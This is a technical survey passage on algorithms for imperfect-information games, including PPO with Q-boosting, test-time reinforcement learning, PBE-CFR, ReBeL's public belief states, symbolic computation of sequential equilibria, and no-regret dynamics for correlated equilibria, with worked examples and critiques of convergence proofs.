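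One study compared seven algorithms on five games small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Each algorithm was run on each game with 50 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds, and the best five settings were then rerun with ten new seeds. The 7,000 runs of ten million steps each took over 345,000 processor hours. PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third generic method did best, and about equally well. The neural version of CFR was far behind in every game. Neural fictitious play and regularized Nash dynamics came close in some games but usually did worse.

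Rudolph and colleagues warn that four of the games are similar, that they tested only one version of each rival approach, and that exploitability was still falling after ten million steps. They also invite scrutiny of how they tuned the methods they expected to do worse.

The benchmark says something about rare positions too. If each step is one decision, ten million steps can visit at most this share of each game's information sets:

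| Game | Information sets | Largest share visited | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 64% | 0.018 |
| Dark hex, 3×3 | 6.1 million | all | 1.000 |
| Abrupt dark hex, 3×3 | 27.3 million | 37% | 0.384 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | all | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 43% | 0.550 |

In the dark and phantom games, players can't see each other's moves. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. Every game passes through the same few opening information sets, so training visits fewer distinct sets than the total number of moves played. Exploitability in these games therefore depends heavily on how the network plays at positions it has never seen. For abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, with up to nine actions, the bound of Bai and colleagues gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ games at ε = 0.1.

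Exploitability still leaves much of the play untested. Player 1 wins dark hex with certainty in equilibrium, so no opponent can do better against player 2 than an equilibrium strategy does. Every strategy of player 2, even moving at random, therefore has zero exploitability. The comparison doesn't test how well programs play second in dark hex, just as it wouldn't test the guess in Guess-the-Ace.

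PPO in its usual form counts the payoff and entropy bonus at an information set only when play reaches it. A strategy profile that training leaves unchanged is therefore an AQRE, and in Guess-the-Ace player 2 guesses well in an AQRE. But at precision λ = 20, player 1 makes the offer only once in 330 million games, so once player 1 has learned to quit, almost no training games can correct player 2's guess if it drifts.

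### Getting more out of each visit

Fan and Farina made each visit more informative. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate V(s), the expected payoff at position s. During training the critic sees the hidden information as well. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation (GAE), adds up the surprises that follow an action:

estimate = δₜ + κ·δₜ₊₁ + κ²·δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

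At the end of the game the actual payoff takes the place of the next V. The weight κ is usually 0.95.

In matching pennies, player 1 wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Suppose player 1 has chosen heads and player 2 mixes 50/50. Heads has an advantage of zero, but player 2's choice produces a surprise of +1 or −1, so with κ = 1 the advantage estimate is +1 or −1 even if the critic is perfect. This noise fades in chess as players settle on their best moves, but it persists in games with hidden information because equilibrium play is random.

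Q-boosting fixes this with a critic that estimates the value of each action at each position. It measures a surprise as V(sₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ), where V is now the average of the action values under the current strategy. The random choice of an action no longer counts as a surprise, and with an exact critic the estimate equals the true advantage. Fan and Farina prove that Q-boosting with a sufficiently accurate critic has a smaller error than GAE with a perfect critic, provided some later choice is random between actions of different value. Halving the standard deviation of an estimate gives the same precision from a quarter of the visits, but this doesn't help at information sets that play never reaches.

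In three of the mid-sized games, PPO with Q-boosting had exploitability more than 15% lower than tuned competing methods and used about 5% more computation. In the three-player card game Dou Dizhu, it beat the previous best program by 0.152 points per deal over 100,000 deals. In no-limit Texas hold'em, it won 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the program Slumbot over a million hands, a result Fan and Farina do not call decisive. No theorem guarantees that PPO with Q-boosting converges with neural networks, and the exploitability results measure only closeness to Nash equilibrium.

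### Positions outside the training data

If a program stores its strategies in a table, as QFR does, an information set it never visits keeps its starting strategy. A neural network returns probabilities for any input, and at an unvisited set these depend on weights fitted to other positions. This can work well. For example, a poker network that has learned to fold weak hands to large bets will probably also fold them to a large bet of a size it has never seen.

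It can also go wrong, because the network doesn't choose separately at each information set. Suppose a network treats two sets alike, so it must choose the same action at both. Play reaches the first set in every game, and action a is better than b there by 0.01. Play reaches the second once in 10,000 games, and b is better there by 1. The first set contributes 0.01 to the policy gradient and the second 0.0001, so the network learns to choose a and loses 1 relative to b whenever play reaches the second set. A larger network could learn to tell the two sets apart, but so few visits to the second provide little training signal for doing so. Further training at other sets can also change the network's choice at an unvisited set.

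Two common remedies increase the number of visits. One is exploring starts, which begin some training games at the neglected information set. The designer must decide how often to start from each position inside it, and these frequencies act as the player's beliefs. In the game with Out, L and R, player 2 learns l if more than 9/19 of the starts come after L, and r if fewer do. In Guess-the-Ace, starting half the games with the ace on top would make both guesses look equally good. Exploring starts lead towards a sequential equilibrium only if the frequencies match those of fully mixed strategies close to actual play.

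Off-policy data come from games played with strategies other than the current ones, such as older versions or versions that explore more. If only the learner explores, beliefs at its own information sets don't change, because its contribution cancels out of them. If the opponent explores, the beliefs depend on its exploratory moves. The program can correct for this by reweighting each game by its probability under the opponent's real strategy, but a move that this strategy never makes gets weight zero, so the correction discards the games that exploration was meant to supply. Without the correction, the learner prepares for an opponent who trembles, as it does when action probabilities have a floor.

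Games played with earlier strategies likewise reflect the beliefs those strategies produced. Fan and Farina reuse these games only to train the critic, which estimates the value of individual positions and so needs no beliefs. They train the strategy on new games.

### Learning at the position that arises

A program can also wait until a real game reaches a position and then train there. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, start from a "blueprint" strategy learned by ordinary self-play. At each decision, a second network, the belief model, generates possible histories that fit what the player has seen. The program plays training games from those histories for a few seconds and updates its strategy. Every training game therefore includes the player's current information set, even if it came up only once in 10,000 games of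 ordinary self-play.

Fixed beliefs make this risky, as a version of matching pennies shows. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, and player 1 then guesses. Player 1 wins 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. In equilibrium, both play heads with probability 2/3. If player 1's belief is fixed at that 2/3 chance of heads, either guess wins 2/3 on average, so training could end with player 1 always guessing heads. That is a best reply to the belief, but an opponent who notices can switch to tails, and player 1 will win nothing.

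Kubicek and colleagues use two safeguards. One lets the opponent in the training games choose between entering the position and taking a fixed payoff, representing what it could get against the blueprint. Earlier work had proved that if this payoff is the best the opponent could get, every equilibrium of the enlarged game is at most as exploitable as the blueprint. The program instead sets the payoff to the critic's estimate.

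The other safeguard penalizes distance from the blueprint. If the blueprint has exploitability e, the penalty has strength η and no payoff exceeds R, then solving the whole game with this penalty gives exploitability of at most

e + R · √(4e/η)

With e = 0.02, η = 0.2 and R = 1, this is 0.65, so the bound is reassuring only when the blueprint is already extremely good. Both safeguards limit exploitability, which measures distance from Nash equilibrium, but they don't bound conditional regret.

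In three small games, a few seconds of training per decision made weak blueprints much less exploitable, but slightly worsened the strongest blueprints for Leduc hold'em and the bidding game Goofspiel. For larger games, Kubicek and colleagues compared the method with a blueprint that spent the same extra computing time on training from the start of the game. In Battleship, training from the position reached in play won over 80% of games, while the single-step update used in the Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues gained only a little.

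The program discards the new weights after every game. When Kubicek and colleagues kept them, improving play at one position also changed play at others through the shared weights and made overall play worse. The belief model learns from games that the blueprint plays against itself, so it has no examples of which hidden positions are likely at an information set the blueprint never reaches. The strategies it supports have the same weakness.

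## Learning strategies and beliefs together

A program can compute a belief for every information set by a fixed rule, rather than learning beliefs from self-play, and use these beliefs when it updates the strategies. This method returns a complete assessment, and its play after an unexpected move depends largely on the rule.

### Regret weighted by belief

Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, adapted CFR to look for a PBE in Bonanno's sense. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, starts with uniform strategies and uniform beliefs and repeats four steps:

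1. It goes through the whole tree and computes what each action is worth at each position under the current strategies.
2. At each information set, it averages these values using the current beliefs and adds each action's regret to a running total.
3. It uses regret matching to turn the totals into new strategies.
4. It computes new beliefs from the new strategies.

The regret in step 2 is

gₜ(I, a) = Σ_h μₜ(h) · [value of a at h − value of h under σₜ]

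After the last round, the program takes the plain average of the strategies at each information set and recomputes the beliefs from that average.

CFR multiplies the regret at I by the probability that chance and the other players lead there, and it weights the average strategy by the player's own reach probability. PBE-CFR drops both weights, so it keeps learning at full speed at positions that play no longer reaches. In the earlier game where player 2 can take a sure 0.4 or pass, CFR left player 2 planning to pass because player 1 stopped making offers after round 1. In PBE-CFR, the plan to pass counts in full in round 2 and adds 0.4 to the regret for not taking the sure payment. Player 2 then takes the payment with probability 0.875 in round 3 and with certainty from round 4 on. In Safe-or-risky, the average probability of choosing −1,000 at the second choice is 1/(2T) after T rounds of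 PBE-CFR, whereas under CFR it stays at one half.

### Beliefs from a plausibility order

If play reaches an information set with positive probability, step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Elsewhere it uses Bonanno's AGM-consistency, which relies on a plausibility order, a ranking of all positions in the tree with three properties:

- No move leads to a position more plausible than the one before it.
- At every position at least one action keeps the plausibility unchanged, and the same actions do so at every position in the information set.
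- Every chance outcome keeps the plausibility unchanged.

An assessment is AGM-consistent if, for some plausibility ranking of this kind, its strategies give positive probability to exactly the actions that keep plausibility unchanged, and its beliefs give positive probability to exactly the most plausible positions in each information set. In Bonanno's three-player game with the profile (c, d, f), player 2 plans d, so the position after b and e is less plausible than the position after b and d. Player 3 must therefore give the position after b and e probability zero.

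PBE-CFR builds a ranking from the current strategies and divides the belief at an unreached information set equally among the most plausible positions. In the game with Out, L and R, player 2 then assigns probability 1/2 to L and learns to play l, as with a uniform floor.

### Why the result need not be a sequential equilibrium

Equal division ignores how likely chance is to lead to each position. Suppose the tree for Guess-the-Ace has two chance outcomes, "ace" with probability 1/52 and "not the ace" with probability 51/52. If player 1 never makes the offer, the two positions after an offer are equally plausible, so PBE-CFR gives each a belief of 1/2, and both guesses look worth $500. Consistency requires a belief of 1/52 in the ace. If the tree for the same game instead has 52 chance outcomes, one for each card, equal division gives each card 1/52, so the belief in the ace is correct.

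The ranking itself is also too permissive. *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* (Bonanno) shows that, in games without chance moves, it must also be possible to number the ranks so that an action lowers plausibility by the same amount at every position in an information set. The numbers act as exponents of a tiny tremble ε, so an action that lowers plausibility by 2 has a probability of order ε². Applied to Guess-the-Ace, the same condition rules out the belief that an offer means the ace is certainly on top, which AGM-consistency alone allows. But rankings only determine which positions get positive belief, so even this condition allows the 50/50 belief.

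Equal division can also violate Bayes' rule between one unreached information set and the next. Suppose player 1 can quit or make an offer of type A or B, and player 2 can't see the type. Player 1 always quits. After an offer, player 2 can either stop and receive 0.4 or continue. If player 2 continues, the game goes on with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and otherwise ends with no payment. If the game goes on, player 2 guesses the type and wins 1 if right.

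PBE-CFR gives A and B probability 1/2 at both of player 2's information sets. At the second, both guesses then look equally good, so a 50/50 guess has no regret. Continuing is therefore worth only 0.25, less than the 0.4 from stopping, so stopping has no regret either. But continuing and then guessing A is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Checking one action at a time does not reveal this, because the check uses a belief of 1/2 in A at the second information set, where it should be 0.9. *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* (Graf, Engesser and Nebel, 2024) gives another game in which inconsistent beliefs keep a profitable plan from being detected.

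### A gap in the convergence proof

Konicki and colleagues state a theorem that, in two-player zero-sum games, the assessment returned by PBE-CFR becomes sequentially rational as the number of rounds T grows. Regret matching guarantees that the regret at each information set, averaged over the rounds, falls as 1/√T. But this regret is measured using each round's strategies and beliefs, whereas sequential rationality concerns the regret of the average strategies under the beliefs computed from them. Konicki and colleagues write that the first regret bounds the second "by definition" and give no derivation.

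The two quantities can differ after two rounds of the Out, L and R game. In this game, player 2 gets 1 for l after L and 0.9 for r after R.

| | Out | L | R | Belief in L | Value of l | Value of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the two beliefs and values | | | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average play, with its Bayes belief | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

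If player 2 chooses l in both rounds, its average regret is zero, since r would have earned less. But against player 1's average strategy, l earns 0.86 less than r. CFR avoids this problem by weighting the first round by 0.02 and the second by 1, which gives r a much higher weighted payoff than l. PBE-CFR would not produce these two rounds, because player 1 prefers Out, so the example shows only that the step in the proof is not an identity.

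In Guess-the-Ace, an actual run of the algorithm has the same problem. With two chance outcomes and uniform starting beliefs, both guesses look worth $500 in round 1, so player 2 has no regret and stays at 50/50, while player 1 learns to quit. From round 2 on, play doesn't reach player 2's information set, so the belief stays at 1/2 and player 2's regrets stay at zero. If the final average over T rounds includes round 1, player 1's average strategy makes the offer with probability 1/(2T), and Bayes' rule gives a final belief of 1/52 that the card is the ace. Player 2's 50/50 guess then gives up about $481 whenever an offer comes, however long the program runs.

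The published pseudocode is unclear about whether the average includes round 1. If the average leaves out round 1, the final belief is 1/2, and the output is a PBE by the algorithm's own definition but not a sequential equilibrium. Starting from Bayes beliefs would fix this example, because player 2 would learn the right guess in round 1 and keep it, but the proof would still be missing a step.

Belief update fictitious play, an earlier method from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Ju, Fang and Luo, 2024), avoids the mismatch by responding to the averages themselves. It stores an average strategy and a belief for each information set. In every step, it moves each average towards the best action against the other averages, given the belief. If all steps have equal weight and the starting strategies are fully mixed, this is the fictitious play of Hendon and colleagues with stored beliefs, so their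 theorem about its limits applies.

Ju and colleagues assert that the strategies and beliefs form a PBE, but they try to prove only that their process converges like ordinary fictitious play. For that proof, they need to show that a sum of error terms vanishes, but they argue only that each term does. The number of terms grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the sum need not vanish. In five-rank Leduc poker, their program earned about 48.5% more than CFR against opponents who make mistakes.

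### Tests of PBE-CFR

Konicki and colleagues tested PBE-CFR on about 2,000 games generated by policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method for games that are available only as a simulator and are too large to write down. PSRO solves a small model of the game, uses reinforcement learning in the simulator to train a best reply to the solution, adds that reply to the model, and repeats. The simulated games were variants of Goofspiel with three or four rounds, random payoffs for each player and hidden chance outcomes.

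Each solution's worst-case local regret is the most that a player could gain by changing one action at any information set, given that play has reached that set and given the beliefs there. The table gives averages over the games.

| Rounds of PBE-CFR | Four chance outcomes | Five chance outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

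Payoffs in these games are around 10, so the remaining regret is about a thousandth of a typical payoff. But it hardly falls after the first thousand rounds. A rate of 1/√T would cut it to about a third between 500 and 5,000 rounds, but it fell by only 30% and 15%. The games are not zero-sum, and Konicki and colleagues give no convergence theorem for such games. If regret stopped falling in only a minority of the games, that would be enough to produce this pattern.

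Players in these games move several times, so dividing belief equally could also make the measure miss a profitable plan that changes several actions, as in the game with the secret offer. Konicki and colleagues do not report the local regret of CFR's solutions, so it is unclear how much PBE-CFR improved on them.

PBE-CFR usually took longer than CFR on the same games, but its running time was of the same order of magnitude. Its operations per round grow in proportion to the number of positions times the square of the largest number of actions at any position, because the program compares the actions at each position in pairs to build the ranking.

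They then used PBE-CFR as the solver inside PSRO and compared it with CFR. They measured how much players could gain in the full game by deviating from a Nash equilibrium of the model. In a bargaining game, neither solver was clearly better over 25 trials. CFR was slightly ahead when PSRO could extend the model at four information sets per step, and PBE-CFR was slightly ahead at eight. In the Goofspiel variant, PBE-CFR mostly led to better models, though over only five trials. Konicki and colleagues suggest that beliefs matter more in this game because the second player never sees the first player's current move. In the bargaining models, many information sets contain a single position, so the player has no uncertainty about which position they are in.

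### Making beliefs part of the position

PBE-CFR still needs one strategy for each information set, and it derives the beliefs from the strategies. Another family of methods treats beliefs as part of the state of the game. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, by Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, illustrates this with a card game in which two players each hold one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of each action for each possible card, and the referee draws the action for the card the player actually holds. Everyone can then update the probability of each card by Bayes' rule.

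If the players of the original game know each other's strategies, the two games are strategically the same. The second has no hidden information because its state is public. This state, called a public belief state, consists of the actions so far and 104 probabilities, one per card for each player. A move in this game consists of 156 numbers, three for each card.

ReBeL, a program published in 2020, trains a neural network to estimate what each possible hand is worth at a public belief state. The network needs the beliefs as input because a position with hidden information has no fixed value without them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example from three-card poker. After player 1 checks, the public history is only "check", but the value of the position depends on which cards player 1 would check with.

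During training, ReBeL builds a tree of the next few moves and runs CFR on it, using the network's estimates at the bottom. The values CFR finds at the top become training data for the network. ReBeL then picks a random CFR iteration, follows its strategies to a belief state at the bottom of the tree, and starts again from there. One player sometimes acts at random so training also covers unlikely states.

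In Guess-the-Ace, the value of an offer to player 2 is $1,000 times the larger of q and 1 − q, where q is the belief in the ace. The network estimates this value given that the offer was made, so the loss from a bad guess isn't scaled down when the offer is rare. But if player 1's computed strategy never makes the offer, Bayes' rule still gives zero divided by zero, and q has to come from some other rule. Brown and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method learns accurate values for every belief state that could come up in play, and that play based on these values approximates a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. They don't claim that it approximates a stronger equilibrium.

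*Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games* (2021) describes a method that aims for good play from every decision point. The method trains strategies from the last round of a game backwards, on positions and beliefs drawn at random. The program therefore has trained strategies for many beliefs that its own play would never produce, but it still needs a way to choose which belief to adopt after an unexpected move.

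### Slack in the belief game

Solving the public belief game can also produce a bad strategy for the original game, as Brown and colleagues show with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which stakes double if either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. If player 2 knows that player 1 plays this way, every reply earns zero on average, so always choosing rock is as good as any other reply. Player 1 cannot exploit this in the belief game because player 1 has already announced a strategy. In the original game, however, player 1 can switch to paper and win every time.

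Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023), in *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that an equilibrium of the belief game can correspond to a maximally exploitable strategy. ReBeL avoids this by repeating its training procedure during real games. It stops CFR at a random round and acts as though both players were following that round's strategies. Any single round may produce a lopsided strategy, such as always choosing rock, but choosing the round at random produces the equilibrium proportions on average.

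Sokota and colleagues instead change the objective, for instance by adding a small entropy bonus, so that every subgame has a unique equilibrium. They prove that the equilibrium of the belief game then corresponds to the equilibrium of the original game under the same changed objective, and that this equilibrium can be made as close to a Nash equilibrium as desired.

With an entropy bonus, the exact solutions reached in the limit approach sequential equilibria as the bonus shrinks, though their theorem doesn't mention this. This happens because payoffs and bonuses are both weighted by the probability of reaching them, as in the regularized game of Liu and colleagues. A neural network only approximates these solutions.

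### How far public beliefs scale

ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. In four small versions of liar's dice, its exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024 when it used CFR, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for CFR run on the whole game. ReBeL needed to train on beliefs that arise in self-play, because a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful about a simplified form of hold'em.

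The network's input grows with the number of private situations that fit the public record. A poker player has only 1,326 possible two-card hands, but Brown and colleagues consider the approach intractable for games like Recon Chess, in which the players share very little information. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) applies public belief states to competitive Pokémon battles by keeping beliefs about only the opponent's hidden set-up. It treats its own set-up as known to the opponent, which makes the problem smaller but gives up the advantage of secrecy.

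Other programs do not use public belief states. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes the Stratego program Ataraxos, which uses a belief network to generate likely arrangements of the hidden pieces. This network has the same weakness as the belief model in test-time training, because it too learns only from self-play. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board.

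### Auctions with a check on the answer

In an auction with several rounds, public beliefs can stay small enough for a program to check the equilibrium it computes. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) studies auctions in which each bidder knows what the goods are worth to them and the auctioneer announces some information, such as the winning bid, after every round. A bid in the first round can reveal the bidder's valuation to rivals in the second.

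Their program divides the possible valuations into intervals, usually 100, and requires a bidder to bid the same amount throughout an interval. Only finitely many bids can then occur, so only finitely many public beliefs can follow. After an unexpected bid, the program picks one of these beliefs. The definition of PBE they use allows this because it does not restrict beliefs after events of probability zero.

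With the beliefs included in the state, the program can work backwards. It solves the last round for every public belief, then the round before, and so on. Within a round, it repeatedly computes each bidder's best reply and moves the bidder's strategy part of the way towards it. This need not converge, so a second phase measures how much a bidder could still gain. Thoma and colleagues prove that

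loss at a public belief ≤ loss in this round + largest loss at any public belief that can follow

They also show that checking the ends of the valuation intervals is enough. This bounds the gain from a better strategy for every valuation and every history, so it bounds conditional regret, whereas exploitability measures only the average loss over the whole auction. In practice, the program estimates payoffs by sampling and searches for the best bids numerically, so the reported number approximates the bound.

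Twelve of their test settings had known equilibria. The computed strategies were on average within 0.003 to 0.014 of these equilibria, and each setting took between 3 and 176 core hours. They then solved a two-round auction that nobody had solved analytically. One good is sold in each round. One local bidder wants the first good, another wants the second, and a global bidder wants both. No bidder could gain more than about 0.00015 by changing strategy, where values go up to 1 for the local bidders and 2 for the global bidder. The global bidder underbids in the first round if the pair is worth less than 1.1 to it, because it might win the first good and then lose the second. Above 1.1, it bids truthfully.

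Arbitrary beliefs are less of a problem in the auction than in Guess-the-Ace. Bidders know their own valuations, so in a version with finitely many valuations and bids, the trembles could differ across valuations. Kreps–Wilson consistency would then also allow almost any belief about a bidder who made an unexpected bid. But it would not allow that bid to change beliefs about a third bidder who had done nothing unusual, which the auction definition does allow.

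### All sequential equilibria at once

For small games, a computer can find every sequential equilibrium exactly. Graf and colleagues write the definition as one finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the action probabilities and the beliefs.

Sequential rationality is the easier part. In the game with Out, L and R, let q be player 2's belief in L, y the probability of l, and V = yq + (1 − y) · 0.9(1 − q) the resulting payoff. The conditions are

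q ≤ V and 0.9(1 − q) ≤ V

y · (q − V) = 0 and (1 − y) · (0.9(1 − q) − V) = 0

The first line requires that neither action beat the current strategy, and the second requires that player 2 use only best actions. The solutions fall into three families: y = 1 with q above 9/19, y = 0 with q below 9/19, and any y with q equal to 9/19. Checking one action at a time is enough here because the system also enforces consistency.

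Consistency is harder to express because it refers to infinite sequences of strategies. Suppose that after L or R chance decides whether player 2 or player 3 moves, and neither learns which letter player 1 chose. If player 1 always chooses Out, each of them may hold any belief, but the two beliefs must agree. Under any fully mixed profile, both players' odds of L against R equal the ratio of player 1's two probabilities, so

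μ₂(L) · μ₃(R) = μ₂(R) · μ₃(L)

Player 1's probabilities cancel out, so the equation still holds in the limit even if those probabilities go to zero. AGM-consistency, as PBE-CFR uses it, would let player 2 assign probability 0.9 to L while player 3 assigns it 0.1.

Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny showed that finitely many equations of this kind are equivalent to consistency. Taking logarithms turns products of probabilities into sums, and each equation corresponds to a combination of these sums in which the tremble probabilities cancel. Graf and colleagues worked out the omitted steps and wrote a program that generates the equations and solves them with Mathematica. They believe it is the first program to find sequential equilibria of general finite games symbolically. The program describes the full set of solutions, even if there are infinitely many, and can leave payoffs or chance probabilities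 as symbols. Cao and Dang use their own characterization to find all the sequential equilibria of two small games by hand.

The program may have to examine up to 3^M cases to generate the equations, where M is the number of actions plus the number of pairs of positions that share an information set. With ten actions and ten such pairs, that is about 3.5 billion cases, although the program can skip many of them. The time needed to solve the equations is doubly exponential in the number of unknowns.

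## Games that are not zero-sum, and more than two players

Most of the convergence proofs so far assume two players with strictly opposed interests. In other games, finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players, and players who each minimize their own regret need not approach one. Their joint play instead approaches a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint strategies from which no player gains by deviating. There are several kinds of correlated equilibrium, some stricter than others, and most of them constrain behaviour at unreached information sets no more than a Nash equilibrium does.

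### What independent learners approach

In the zero-sum proof, the players' actual payoffs cancel when their regrets are added up, but in other games they don't. The version of Lloyd Shapley's game that Morrill and colleagues use is rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both players −1. Learners can cycle through the six outcomes that have a winner. If each outcome takes up a sixth of the rounds, both players earn 0 on average. Either player would have averaged −1/3 by making the same choice every round, so neither has any regret and the cycle can go on forever. In the Nash equilibrium, where both players mix equally and independently, each earns −1/3 on average.

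Let μ be the record of play, a distribution that gives each joint strategy s its share of the rounds. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player i and every fixed strategy s′ᵢ,

Σ_s μ(s) · [u_i(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − u_i(s)] ≤ 0

The left-hand side is what player i would have gained per round by always playing s′ᵢ. So if all players have vanishing external regret, their record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in any game with any number of players. This result holds for CFR, but it concerns only the joint record of play, and the players' separate average strategies need not be in equilibrium with each other.

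The guarantee is weak. In a coordination game, for example, two players each earn 1 if both choose Left or both choose Right, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 also has a third action, which counts as Left but lowers player 1's payoff by 0.1, so plain Left is always better. Suppose that in half the rounds player 1 uses this third action and player 2 chooses Left, and in the other half both choose Right. Player 1 earns 0.95 on average, while any fixed choice would have earned at most 0.5. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although player 1 uses a strictly dominated action half the time.

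Player 1 could do better by replacing costly Left with plain Left whenever it comes up. Internal regret measures the gain from replacing one action with another in this way. If it vanishes for all players of a simultaneous-move game, the record of play approaches a correlated equilibrium in Robert Aumann's original sense. In such an equilibrium, a mediator could draw a joint strategy from μ and privately tell each player their part, and no player would gain by disobeying.

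These results need only uncoupled learning, in which a player's choices do not depend on the other players' payoffs. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Converging to Forgiving Correlated Equilibria* (Hugh Zhang, 2022) cites a 2003 proof by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that no uncoupled procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

### Trigger regret

In one kind of correlated equilibrium for game trees, a mediator gives each player a complete plan at the start. The number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such an equilibrium. Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE), in which the mediator still draws complete plans in advance but reveals each recommended action only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player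 who disobeys gets no further recommendations.

The rule that advice stops keeps the number of possible deviations small. If advice continued, a player's decision could depend on all the earlier recommendations, and with n actions at each of d earlier information sets, there are nᵈ possible sequences of them. According to the corrected version of *Efficient Deviation Types* by Morrill and colleagues, the original definition let the advice continue, and the narrower definition became standard because it is tractable.

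Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021) gave the first uncoupled dynamics that converge to the set of EFCEs, in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*. They measure regret against trigger agents. A trigger agent is defined by an information set I, an action a and a continuation plan. It obeys every recommendation until the mediator recommends a at I, then follows its plan for the rest of the game. A player's trigger regret is the most that any trigger agent would have gained over all past rounds. If no player's trigger regret exceeds R after T rounds, the empirical distribution of play is an EFCE up to an error of R/T. A player with two actions at each of 30 information sets has only 60 possible triggers, one for each pair of I and a.

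To keep trigger regret low, the players use a general construction by Geoffrey Gordon and colleagues. In each round the learner first chooses a transformation φₜ, a rule that turns one strategy into another, by ordinary regret minimization over the set of allowed transformations. It then plays a strategy xₜ that φₜ leaves unchanged, so that φₜ(xₜ) = xₜ. If uₜ is the payoff function in round t, the regret for not having chosen some other transformation φ is

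Σₜ [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(φₜ(xₜ))] = Σₜ [uₜ(φ(xₜ)) − uₜ(xₜ)]

The right-hand side is the player's regret for not having applied φ to its own play, so low regret in choosing among the transformations implies low regret of the required kind.

Suppose there is a single choice between A and B, and φₜ moves 30% of the weight on A to B and 10% of the weight on B to A. The strategy that φₜ leaves unchanged plays A with probability 1/4, because 0.3 × 1/4 equals 0.1 × 3/4. In a game tree, the allowed transformations are mixtures of trigger deviations. Farina and colleagues find the unchanged strategy by working from the top of the tree down, in time polynomial in the tree's size. Each player then draws a pure plan from this strategy. With high probability, the error of the record falls as 1/√T.

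Later work sped this up for the case where all players use the same kind of algorithm, so that each player's payoffs change slowly. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) gives dynamics with trigger regret of order T^(1/4) after T rounds. Anagnostides, Farina and Sandholm (2022), in *Near-Optimal Φ-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, reduced it to order log T. Leaving out constants that depend on the game, the error after a million rounds is 0.001 when regret is of order √T, 0.00003 when it is of order T^(1/4) and 0.000014 when it is of order log T.

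An EFCE still does not require sensible play at information sets that are never reached. A trigger counts only if the mediator gives the recommendation, which happens only when play reaches the information set. In Guess-the-Ace, if the mediator always tells player 1 to quit and would tell player 2 to guess "ace" if player 2 got to move, these recommendations form an EFCE.

### Where CFR goes instead

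CFR does not minimize trigger regret. Morrill and colleagues show this by adding a bet to Shapley's game. After choosing an item, player 1 privately predicts whether player 2 has chosen rock. A correct prediction of "rock" earns a bonus b, and a correct prediction of "not rock" earns b/3.

Suppose play follows the even cycle. The table gives the value of each prediction to player 1 in the rounds where player 1 chose the item, and the value that CFR computes.

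| Player 1's item | Chance of rock in those rounds | "Rock" | "Not rock" | "Rock", by CFR | "Not rock", by CFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | b/3 | b/3 | 2b/9 |
| Paper or scissors | 1/2 | b/2 | b/6 | b/3 | 2b/9 |

CFR leaves out the player's own reach probability, so it values a prediction as if player 1 had chosen the same item in every round. Player 2 chooses rock in a third of all rounds, which makes "rock" look like the better prediction whatever player 1 has chosen. That prediction is always wrong when player 1 has also chosen rock. In experiments with bonuses of 0.003, 0.3 and 30, the gap between CFR's play and even EFCCE stopped shrinking. EFCCE is a coarse version of EFCE in which players must decide whether to obey at an information set before they see the recommendation there.

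CFR does better than the EFCE dynamics in a different respect, because its record of play approaches observable sequential rationality in any game, with any number of players. Morrill and colleagues define this property as a condition on a mediator's distribution. At every information set I, the player must not gain by adopting any plan from I onwards, where the gain is averaged over the mediator's draws and weighted by the probability that chance and the other players lead to I.

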